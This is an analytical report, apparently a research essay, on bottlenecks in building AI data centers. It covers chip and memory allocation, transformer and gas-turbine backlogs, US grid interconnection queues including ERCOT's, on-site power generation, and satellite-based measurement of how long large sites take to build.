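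But a deposit doesn't guarantee the full amount. Even SK hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Offering more money also helps less at TSMC, because the company holds its prices down.

These figures may exaggerate the shortage, since buyers who expect a cut have a reason to request more than they need. A company that needs 100 units and expects to get 65% of its request will ask for about 154. If every buyer did this, a supplier with just enough capacity to meet all the real needs would still receive requests for about 54% more than it could make. Deposits make over-ordering expensive, which is presumably one reason suppliers want them.

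Paying early can get a buyer more chips without increasing the world's supply. Suppose memory makers can supply enough memory for 10 million accelerators next year, and two groups of buyers want 8 million each. If they share equally, each group gets 5 million. If the first group pays early and gets its full 8 million, the second gets only 2 million. The first group can then train larger models sooner, but the total is still 10 million.

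In the short run, chip designers can get more accelerators from a limited memory supply by putting less memory on each one. SK hynix said some customers were considering eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones for this reason, and press reports named Nvidia as one of them. The loss per stack may be small, because the capacity of each die is growing. If each die went from 3 GB to 4 GB, for example, a stack would shrink only from 36 GB to 32 GB, and the same total memory would fill 12.5% more stacks.

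Over a longer period, a buyer's commitment can pay for new capacity. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker that plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the added capacity due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement. The expansion should increase the world's supply of substrates, although Kinsus is dedicating the new capacity to Nvidia.

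More cash would probably do less in memory. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 while returning about 100 trillion won to shareholders, some of it from one-off investment gains, so it clearly isn't short of money to build with. The long contracts give it some assurance that customers will still be there when a fab opens, which may make it less cautious. SK hynix expects to spend much more in 2027, but most of the resulting memory will arrive after that year.

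### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium give the two companies a partial alternative to Nvidia's chips. They don't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate chips to them, and they avoid paying its gross margin of about 75%, at which hardware that costs $1 to produce sells for about $4.

Companies that design their own chips still depend on many of the same suppliers. The newest TPUs and Trainium chips need the same 3-nanometer wafers, HBM and packaging as Nvidia's Rubin, so making an extra TPU can mean making one fewer Nvidia GPU. These companies also still have to reserve parts early, as Google's component shortages have shown.

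Amazon's purchases are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its cloud division plans to deploy 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs across 2027 and 2028, according to INDmoney, an investing site. Amazon may need them because it can't get as many Trainium chips as it wants, but many of its cloud customers also have software written for Nvidia hardware and may insist on it.

Custom chips can still increase the world's supply if they draw on factories that Nvidia isn't using, or if Google's and Amazon's orders lead suppliers to add capacity. Adding capacity would take roughly two years for substrates and longer for a new memory fab.

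## Supplier order books: transformers, switchgear and gas turbines

The factories that make transformers, switchgear and gas turbines also supply power companies around the world. A customer who orders the largest machines today may not get them until the end of the decade or later.

### What the equipment does and how factories make it

Power lines carry electricity at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, so less energy is lost as heat in the wires. Delivering 200 MW takes about 335 amperes in each of three wires at 345,000 volts, but would take about 278,000 amperes at 415 volts, a common supply for server racks. A large power transformer at the site's substation lowers the voltage to tens of thousands of volts, and smaller transformers near the halls lower it to the level the racks use.

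A large transformer has a core of thin sheets of special magnetic steel, which few mills make. Workers wind insulated copper around the core, dry the assembly in an oven, lower it into a tank and fill the tank with oil. Much of the winding is skilled handwork. Most large units are custom-designed, so factories can't easily build them for stock.

Small bought-in parts can delay a whole transformer. A bushing insulates a live conductor where it passes through a barrier such as the tank wall, and a tap changer adjusts the windings to keep the output voltage steady. Suppliers were quoting lead times of three to five years for the bushings on tap changers from the German company Reinhausen, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

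Switchgear is a row of metal cabinets that hold circuit breakers, copper bars and the relays that detect faults. If a cable shorts, the nearest breaker opens in a fraction of a second and the rest of the site stays on. Medium-voltage switchgear is fairly standardized, and both data centers and power plants need it, so demand is very high, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They think transformers and switchgear are becoming a tighter limit on sites with their own power plants than the generators are.

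A gas turbine generates electricity at a utility's power plant or at the data center. It compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a shaft. The first blades sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so makers cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) identifies blades as the scarcest part. Only four Western firms make them (Precision Castparts, Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters), and these firms also supply jet engine makers. The alloys also use yttrium, which China has placed under export controls.

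### Transformer and switchgear lead times

In June 2026 most critical electrical equipment still took more than a year to arrive, though Knuhtsen and colleagues thought lead times had stabilized somewhat over the previous year. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had enough orders to fill three to four years of production on their main lines.

These figures come from SemiAnalysis, which sells equipment data to investors and argues that the makers' orders are safe. But the accounts of Trench, a Berlin company that makes bushings and other high-voltage parts, give them some support. Trench has about $5 billion in backlog and framework agreements, some extending into the 2030s, according to GE Vernova (2026), which agreed in October to buy it for $9 billion. That is a little over four years of Trench's recent revenue, or less than three years of the $1.9 billion in revenue it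 expects in 2028. Trench also sells coils and measuring equipment, so this is only a rough check on the bushing quotes.

Prices have risen too. GE Vernova attributes part of the improved margins in its backlog, which includes turbines and grid equipment, to "favorable price." Knuhtsen and colleagues report margins above 20% at Vertiv and Schneider, which sell electrical equipment to data centers.

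### The turbine backlog

GE Vernova has the longest order book for gas turbines. At the end of September 2026 it had 122 GW of orders and slot reservations (paid claims on future places in the production schedule). A year earlier GE Vernova (2025) had reported 62 GW. Its own management had not expected such rapid growth. In October 2025 chief executive Scott Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive, but by the end of March 2026 it was 100 GW.

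Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in mid-2026, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW for its large turbines (Jaffe, 2026). Turbine makers used to take orders only 20 months before shipment on average.

GE Vernova plans to raise gas turbine production to 24 GW a year. In twelve months, its orders and reservations have grown from about two and a half years of production at that rate to about five years, so a buyer who waited a year to order would get a turbine about three and a half years later. Siemens Energy has a shorter backlog, about three and a half years at its capacity of roughly 20 GW a year.

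GE Vernova's delivery dates already depend on its expansion. In July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). At its target rate of 24 GW a year, the company would clear the 116 GW backlog in about the spring of 2031. But it had shipped only 3 GW in the previous quarter, and at that pace the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. One quarter may be unrepresentative, but if the factories miss that target, customers near the back of the queue will wait longer than they have been told.

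New orders have since slowed, as Martucci (2026) noted in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. GE Vernova's total grew by 6 GW in the third quarter of 2026, down from 16 GW in the second, but the company still expects it to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

### Large turbines and smaller generators

The longest waits are for heavy-duty turbines, which utilities buy. Many of these run in combined cycle, where the exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine. This makes the plant more than 60% efficient, but also slow to build. Data centers can instead use smaller machines: aeroderivative turbines, which are essentially jet engines adapted for use on the ground; industrial turbines, which work the same way but have a simpler design made for land; and piston engines, which resemble very large car engines.

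| Generator | Typical unit | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | about 400 MW per gas turbine | first open slots after 2030 | about 2 years |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, or 12 for some small units | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | weeks for small units |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for larger engines |

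The heavy-duty turbine slots are from Holbrook and colleagues (September 2026). The other lead times are from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025) and were rising at the time. A new customer for a combined-cycle plant would get a turbine in about 2031 and might not have the full plant running until about 2033.

The smaller machines cost about $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt installed. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, cost $3,000–4,000, but the main supplier, Bloom Energy, can install and start them within weeks of delivery.

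Smaller generators are easier to get partly because utilities, which compete for large turbines, buy few piston engines. Piston engines also run cooler than turbines, so most of their parts can be ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, and more companies can make them. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for on-site power at data centers in late 2025, and 22 by September 2026.

### Why the makers expand slowly

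Gas turbine makers have been through a boom and collapse before. From 1997 to 2002, deregulation in parts of the United States brought in new power companies, and many people expected the internet to need enormous amounts of electricity. Companies such as Calpine and Duke ordered turbines in bulk. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, two and a half times what GE Vernova now plans to make in a year. Orders collapsed after the crash in internet stocks and the accounting scandal at Enron, a large power trader.

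Sales later recovered, and from 2006 to 2016 GE averaged about 20 GW a year and Siemens about 15 GW. Sales fell again between 2017 and 2022, when both companies' output dropped below 10 GW a year. Pandey and colleagues attribute much of the makers' caution to these two slumps.

The blade casters have even more reason to be careful. They are much smaller than the turbine makers, and the second slump came as orders for aircraft engines collapsed during the pandemic. To expand, they would have to hire specialized workers and find more of the rare metals in their alloys, and they could be left with the cost if AI demand then fell. A turbine maker can therefore add machines and assembly workers, as GE Vernova has, and still run short of blades.

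A lack of cash is not constraining the large makers. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 and still had $16.8 billion in cash. Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks after nearly doubling its cash flow, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

| Maker | Product | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
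| GE Vernova | gas turbines | to 24 GW a year, within existing factories |
| Siemens Energy | gas turbines | from about 20 GW a year to over 30 GW by 2028–30, within existing factories |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | gas turbines | 30% more output |
| INNIO | piston engines | from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030 |
| Caterpillar | large piston engines | to nearly three times 2024 output |
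| Bloom Energy | fuel cells | to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 |
| Boom Supersonic | aeroderivative turbines | 200 MW in 2027, 1 GW in 2028, 2 GW in 2029 |
| Hitachi Energy | transformers | new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in 2028 |
| Trench | high-voltage parts | 765-kilovolt equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, from late 2027 |

Engine makers plan to grow much faster than the makers of large turbines, and some have expanded their plans. In December 2025 Caterpillar planned only to double its engine output by 2030. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, was then waiting to see whether the demand would last, but by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues listed it among the companies expanding more aggressively. Boom Supersonic's plan is the most doubtful, because the company set out to build a supersonic airliner and its turbine was still in testing when it announced the plan.

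The expansions look small next to recent orders. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for generators to power AI sites directly, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, orders would total about 80 GW a year, while GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make about 54 GW a year for all their customers by around 2030. AI buyers will have to meet much of their demand with engines and fuel cells from other makers, or wait for turbines.

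New transformer capacity typically takes two to three years to add. Hitachi Energy's South Boston plant, announced in September 2025, fits that pattern. The Trench purchase will give GE Vernova more control over the bushings it already buys, but won't by itself increase production. The extra supply will have to come from plants such as the one in Charlotte.

### What a quoted lead time means

A quoted lead time applies only to new orders. Companies that reserved early are already near the front of the queue, so many data centers could get their transformers on time this year even if the quoted lead time is four years. Newcomers face the full wait and also tend to have less money for deposits.

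Even for a newcomer, a long lead time doesn't necessarily delay the data center. In the earlier hypothetical 43-month schedule, the owner orders equipment in month 9 and the grid connection is ready in month 39. Equipment that arrives by month 29 causes no delay, so the lead time can be as long as 20 months. With a lead time of 36 months, training would start 16 months late. The owner could avoid this delay by ordering seven months before the decision to build, but would risk paying for a transformer it has no place to install.

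Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits on turbines, mostly to GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a site for them. Some of these slots are then offered for resale. One sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above once all costs were included. Speculation makes the queue look longer than the real need, but the premium is also evidence that some buyers urgently want turbines. Resale also lets a wealthy buyer get a turbine within a couple of years when the factory is offering delivery in 2031.

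Cancelled data centers do little to shorten the queue. Most never ordered equipment, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and when an order does fall through, the maker can give the slot to the next customer.

Backlog figures cover every kind of customer. GE Vernova's recent turbine deals included buyers in Brazil and Qatar, so the 122 GW does not measure AI capacity. Backlogs can also grow without new demand. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its total backlog rose by $13 billion in the first quarter, but $5 billion of that came with Prolec GE, a transformer maker it had just bought.

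### How buyers get around the queue

The largest cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. They also pay deposits to hold their places in the queue, and 10–15% has become standard for on-site power systems. A power plant for a gigawatt of computers costs around $5 billion, so the deposit comes to $500–750 million before the plant produces anything. As with memory chips, deposits mainly affect which buyers have to wait, although they may also give manufacturers more confidence to expand.

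Other buyers take whatever is available. A permit application for Oracle's campus in New Mexico listed 34 turbines as a mix of GE and Mitsubishi models "depending on availability for purchase". A plant for Meta in Ohio combines three models of industrial turbine with 15 piston engines, which will probably complicate maintenance. Pandey and colleagues observe that orders tend to go to the supplier with open production slots, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities.

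Used equipment can also save time. A refurbished industrial turbine can arrive in under a year, and the developer Fermi America is buying some of its generators this way. ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from Boeing 747s into turbines with nearly the same specifications as a standard GE Vernova model. xAI, the developer of the Colossus sites, avoided the factory queue by renting truck-mounted turbines. These options all depend on a limited stock of existing machines, so they help the first few buyers more than the industry as a whole.

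US sales of new transformers and breakers from Chinese manufacturers have grown markedly over the past year, though few buyers admit to using them. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses equipment from the Chinese company Sieyuan, and they report that several US firms now broker such equipment. Unlike deposits, these imports add to US supply, but a tariff or a security rule could cut them off.

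Prefabrication eases the shortage of workers more than the shortage of parts. Factories assemble switchgear, cables and cooling equipment into modules that crews can connect on site. This cuts on-site labor by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Their firm expects US data center construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. The module maker still has to buy the breakers and transformers that go inside. Late deliveries from a few suppliers were one reason the first phase of a heavily prefabricated Nebius site in New Jersey took six months instead of the planned four.

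## Grid connection queues and power plants built on site

A data center that has ordered its transformers still needs a grid that can supply it. In the United States, new data centers and power plants wait in queues while engineers study how each one would affect the grid. Many AI developers now build their own power plants instead of waiting.

### How the connection process works

A power plant developer first applies to the grid operator for a connection. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant added, looks for equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrades. If the developer accepts that estimate, the operator works out how to physically connect the plant and gives a second quote. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, the utility builds the upgrades, and the plant can start up.

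Developers can withdraw from the queue at any point. The operator may then have to redo the studies for later projects, because those studies assume that the earlier projects will pay for certain upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Many operators now study projects in groups so that one withdrawal has less effect.

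Data centers go through a similar but separate process. In Texas they apply through the local utility, and the grid operator ERCOT reviews the studies. ERCOT also requires a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would react to a sudden dip in voltage. According to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT reported in June 2026 that more than 3.2 GW of large loads could disconnect during a single disturbance. Losing that much demand at once can destabilize the grid.

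### Waiting times

The median time from a power plant's application to its operation rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) also gives 55 months for plants built in 2024. The wait may have peaked, since plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

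These medians cover only completed plants. Of the capacity that entered US queues from 2000 to 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Studies aren't the only obstacle, because more than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

Comparable statistics for data centers are hard to find, and the figures for power plants are a poor substitute. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because transformers or breakers aren't available. ERCOT will use its current study to allocate power for 2028 to 2032, so a project that qualified in July 2026 and depends on that allocation would wait at least a year and a half.

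Delays in bringing new power plants online also hold up data centers indirectly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak demand, rising to over 20 GW by 2030. They expect annual data center additions to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. These are SemiAnalysis forecasts, and the demand figure is especially uncertain. If they are even roughly right, data centers face a limit on how much capacity the grid can add each year as well as a wait to connect, and faster connection studies alone won't remove that limit.

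### What the Texas queue measures

Requests to connect large loads in Texas totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By April 2026 the total was over 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. In June it reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers.

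Nobody expects developers to build all of this. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of the April total as phantom demand. Until recently, an application cost a developer a few million dollars at most, even for a gigawatt, and the developer could hope to sell the site at a profit once it had a place in the queue. Other developers apply in several places for the same project. A company that needs one 500 MW site and applies in four locations adds 2 GW to the queue, of which 1.5 GW will never be built even though the project is genuine. Long waits encourage more of these requests, which make the waits longer. ERCOT designed its old process for 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

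Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, is meant to filter out weaker projects. Applicants must show that they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and accept cuts to their power supply in some circumstances. The utility AEP Texas also lists disclosing overlapping requests among its criteria for complying with the law.

The law separately covers data centers that connect to existing power plants, because they take supply from other customers. In the two arrangements regulators had approved by May 2026, the data center must cut its power use or switch to backup power when ERCOT asks, so the plant can send its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

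Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative applications slowed once the law introduced these requirements. The total doesn't show it, since the queue more than doubled between November and June. A $100,000 fee is also tiny next to the cost of a large data center. The stronger filter may be Batch Zero, a process that regulators approved in June 2026, in which ERCOT studies qualifying projects together. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gives its preliminary sorting of the queue at the end of July:

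| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Has a study but no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Eligible for a share of available capacity | 127 | 114 |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as "base load", which the study includes from the start | 150 | 65 |

Projects accounting for more than half the requested power failed the first eligibility check. The eligible projects still total about 205 GW, or 2.4 times the record peak, so that total isn't a forecast of demand either. Applicants have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, which is less than 0.2% of the site's expected cost. The data firm Enverus estimates that only 21.7 GW will end up in Batch Zero.

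ERCOT also plans to check a sample of projects for purchase orders, land agreements and customer contracts. In August the governor ordered an audit of all data centers in the process before any could advance. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026) in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association, so the pause gives developers another reason to generate their own power.

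### Generating power on site

Some sites with behind-the-meter power have no grid connection, while others also draw power from the grid. Many developers plan to run their own generators for a few years and keep them as backup once the grid connection is ready.

Although AI sites have 75 GW of generators on order, Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of US IT capacity to be running on such generators by the end of 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a gigawatt of computers needs more than a gigawatt of generators. Even so, most of the ordered equipment has yet to enter service. Long delivery times are part of the reason, but a site that has its generators can still run into several other problems.

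The public grid is available about 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year, because it spreads the risk of breakdowns over many plants. An isolated site has to buy its own spare generators. A site that needs 1,000 MW could run on three 400 MW turbines, but it would need a fourth, for a total of 1,600 MW, to keep running at full power when one failed. If it used 4.25 MW piston engines instead, it would need 236, and 10% extra would bring the total to only about 1,100 MW. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County will use more than 500 engines of this size.

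Some companies reduce the need for spares by accepting more downtime. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims for 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and does not equip them with backup generators.

Generators also have to follow changes in the site's power draw, which can swing sharply because chips in a training run tend to start and stop calculating together. At xAI's first Memphis site, swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second put damaging stress on turbine shafts, and the company added batteries to absorb them. Fuel cells and batteries may not supply enough current in a short circuit to trip an ordinary breaker. They deliver at most about twice their normal current, while an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current.

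**Gas supply.** Even with a pipeline near the site, the developer needs a contract that guarantees a daily quantity of gas, and often a new pipe to deliver it. The Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, while its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW.

Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, shows how much a pipeline can delay a site. Its pipeline was due to open on August 15, 2026, but the builder had no approved route by then. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. In September, Holbrook and colleagues, from the same firm, expected first gas in April or May 2027. Such a large change in three months suggests outsiders can't forecast these delays with much confidence.

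US air permit rules require a full federal review of most gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. That review can add years. A fairly clean plant that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour and runs all year reaches the threshold at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt plant would emit almost four times the threshold.

Project Jupiter's developer tried to avoid the review by splitting the site into two plants and promising to keep each just below the 250-ton threshold. State regulators judged the first limits too close to that threshold to enforce. After about 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the plans and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The state's Supreme Court still paused the new permit process in August. In Texas, a 560 MW fuel-cell project got its permit in 26 days for a $900 fee.

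In Caterpillar's example maintenance schedule, each engine gets a partial overhaul every 20,000 running hours, or about every two and a half years in heavy use. A site with 500 engines on that schedule would need 200 of these overhauls a year, about four a week, along with mechanics to do the work and spare engines to cover for those being overhauled.

### Paying more to start sooner

At the higher estimates for new hardware, a site with a gigawatt of computers costs about $50 billion, including $5 billion for its power plant. Doubling the cost of the power plant would raise the total by 10%.

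Holbrook and colleagues think that starting a year earlier is worth far more than the extra $5 billion. They say that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt at gross margins above 90%, which would repay the extra cost in about 20 days. This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the whole gigawatt serves paying customers at current prices, whereas much of AI developers' computing power goes into training, which earns nothing directly. But even with a margin of $10 billion a year, the owner would recover the extra cost in six months.

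Those sums still overstate the value of speed for an owner who can postpone buying chips, because much of the revenue is delayed by a year rather than lost, and the later chips may be better. An owner whose chips have already arrived loses much more from a delay. About two thirds of the $50 billion, or $33 billion, goes on servers and networking. If this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for a year costs about $6.7 billion, which is more than the extra cost if the power plant's price doubled.

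Paying a lot for faster power can make sense even if AI revenue turns out to be modest, but only if the on-site plant actually delivers power sooner than the grid would. If its gas or permit comes a year late, the owner pays the premium and gains nothing.

### Flexible connection

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because planners build them to meet demand during a few peak hours. Under a flexible connection, a data center can connect before all the grid upgrades are ready if it agrees to cut its power use during those hours.

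Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW and existing demand exceeds 90 GW for 50 hours a year. The grid could serve another 10 GW of data centers without new power plants if they cut back during those hours, about 0.6% of the year. As more data centers connect, they would have to cut back for more hours. If existing demand exceeds 80 GW for 400 hours a year, 20 GW of data centers would face cuts during those 400 hours, or 4.6% of the year. Local power lines could also limit how much new demand the grid can accept.

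Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible connections could easily let tens of gigawatts onto the grid nationally, though this is a rough judgment rather than a modeled result. They expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption.

ERCOT now offers two versions. In one, until new lines are ready, ERCOT can order a site to reduce its use when existing lines are overloaded, for example from 150 MW to 100 MW. In the other, a site with its own new generators agrees to a permanent cap on what it takes from the grid, so a 1,000 MW campus might never draw more than 100 MW. ERCOT says the second version doesn't speed up the connection, but it lets more of the campus start operating sooner.

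Developers may be slow to use these options. Power plants already have a similar choice on the major US grids, yet 87% of the capacity applying has opted for the slower, guaranteed service, according to Works in Progress. Plants have a particular reason to choose it, since they would otherwise lose payments for being available at peak demand. Data centers have less to lose, especially if they have batteries or generators that can keep the chips running when grid power is cut.

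### Local objections and household bills

On-site gas plants pollute the air near people's homes, and opponents have gone to court, including over Mississippi's decision to let xAI run turbines without an air permit. The plants also draw noise complaints because their generators run day and night, not only during power cuts. Public opposition can also stop projects that use the grid. In July 2026, New York halted new data center approvals for up to a year, according to Utility Dive.

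Electricity suppliers on PJM, the largest US grid, paid $14.7 billion at a 2025 auction to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, and these costs eventually reach household bills. Growing demand explains only part of the increase. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost about $5.4 billion, or 63% less, if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting five years or more. A data center that generates all its own power adds nothing to demand in these auctions, but it still competes with utilities for gas and turbines.

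## Satellite and permit records of how fast large sites are built

Outsiders can follow the construction of a large data center by satellite once crews start clearing land. Epoch AI publishes dated histories of 99 AI data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. These histories are probably the best public record of how long large sites take to build, although some dates are inferences.

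### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI records three milestones for the largest US sites it tracks: when land clearing or construction first becomes visible, when the first sign of live electrical load or operation appears, and when facility power reaches 1 GW.

The start date usually comes from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program that provides free, low-resolution images about every three days when clouds don't block the view. Counting chillers and generators requires much sharper images, and Epoch AI often has only three to seven of these for a site's whole history.

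The date a building starts running is harder to see. By default, Epoch AI assumes it is 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both. The default looks too short for recent buildings. Epoch AI saw a finished roof on Abilene's Building 4 in September 2025 but now estimates that the building began operating in late May 2026, eight months later.

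Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment outside its buildings, since nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. It multiplies the number of cooling units by an estimated capacity for each, based on its type, size and fans, and divides by an allowance for heat from sources other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

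The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 500 MW, the true value is probably between about 360 and 700 MW. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside. For those, Epoch AI relies on permits, chip data and press reports.

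Company disclosures provide a check on power estimates based on a site's equipment. SpaceX's stock-market filing gave chip counts and power for each phase of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts these to 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. Estimates were about 850 MW from the visible cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines, both within about 10% of that figure.

### Measured building times

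The table shows the five sites that, in November 2025, Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW first. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* covers the Fayetteville site. The 1 GW dates are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for IT power and its usual ratios of facility to IT power.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (16 months) |
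| Amazon, New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Stargate, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | April 2023 | October 2025 (30 months) | not reached |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | September 2025 (41 months) | July 2027, projected (63 months) |

Epoch AI (2025) reported that build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be two years or less. None of these sites had reached 1 GW at the time, and only Colossus 2, which began with an existing building, has since done so within two years. New Carlisle took about six weeks longer than that, a difference well within the uncertainty of the dates. Epoch AI now puts the median at 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing. Applying that median to a Texas site gave a date at the start of 2028, but Epoch AI projected the end of 2028, partly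 because delays are more common than speedups.

SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, times projects from land clearing to the completion of construction. Its *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027* covers 138 projects due to come online in 2025. Meta had the fastest project, but its 11 projects were slower on average than the industry, so SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company.

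Measured build times depend heavily on which milestone counts as the end. Construction can be complete before the chips are running, and a large site opens in stages. The first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene were running after 16 months, but the sites took another 9 and 13 months, respectively, to reach 1 GW.

Measured build time also depends on the starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 16 months, from land clearing seven months before that September to June 2025, when it estimates the same seven buildings were operational. It inferred the June date from its default lag after roof completion, because the roofs had been finished for over five months.

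Prometheus has no obvious start date. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), it began as a conventional data center in 2017, and its plans changed in early 2025. It would take about two and a half years from that change to reach 1 GW, half the time shown in the table.

### Checking the projections

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI projected when each of the five sites would reach 1 GW, using construction progress and the companies' own schedules, and none of the sites was early.

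| Site | Date projected in November 2025 | Date in the latest records | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline 1 GW) | finished in June 2026 at about 0.76 GW | never reached 1 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027, projected | 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | 4 months |

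The median slip of four months was large relative to the work remaining, because construction was well under way when Epoch AI made these projections. Across the four sites with a date, the remaining work took roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as projected. Colossus 2 was projected to need about three more months but took seven, and Abilene was projected to need eight but took twelve.

Some of the apparent delay is measurement error. Epoch AI's dates for the largest sites are often wrong by up to three months, so New Carlisle may not have been late. Colossus 2 may have passed 1 GW at any time between April, when it had 490 MW of IT power, and mid-June. Fayetteville's size seems to have been overestimated more than its construction was delayed, although its last two buildings started only in June. The dates also depend on the assumed ratio of facility power to IT power, for which Epoch AI used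 about 1.3 in November 2025 and now uses 1.2 for companies like Meta. At 1.3, Prometheus would reach 1 GW in April 2027, still 11 months late.

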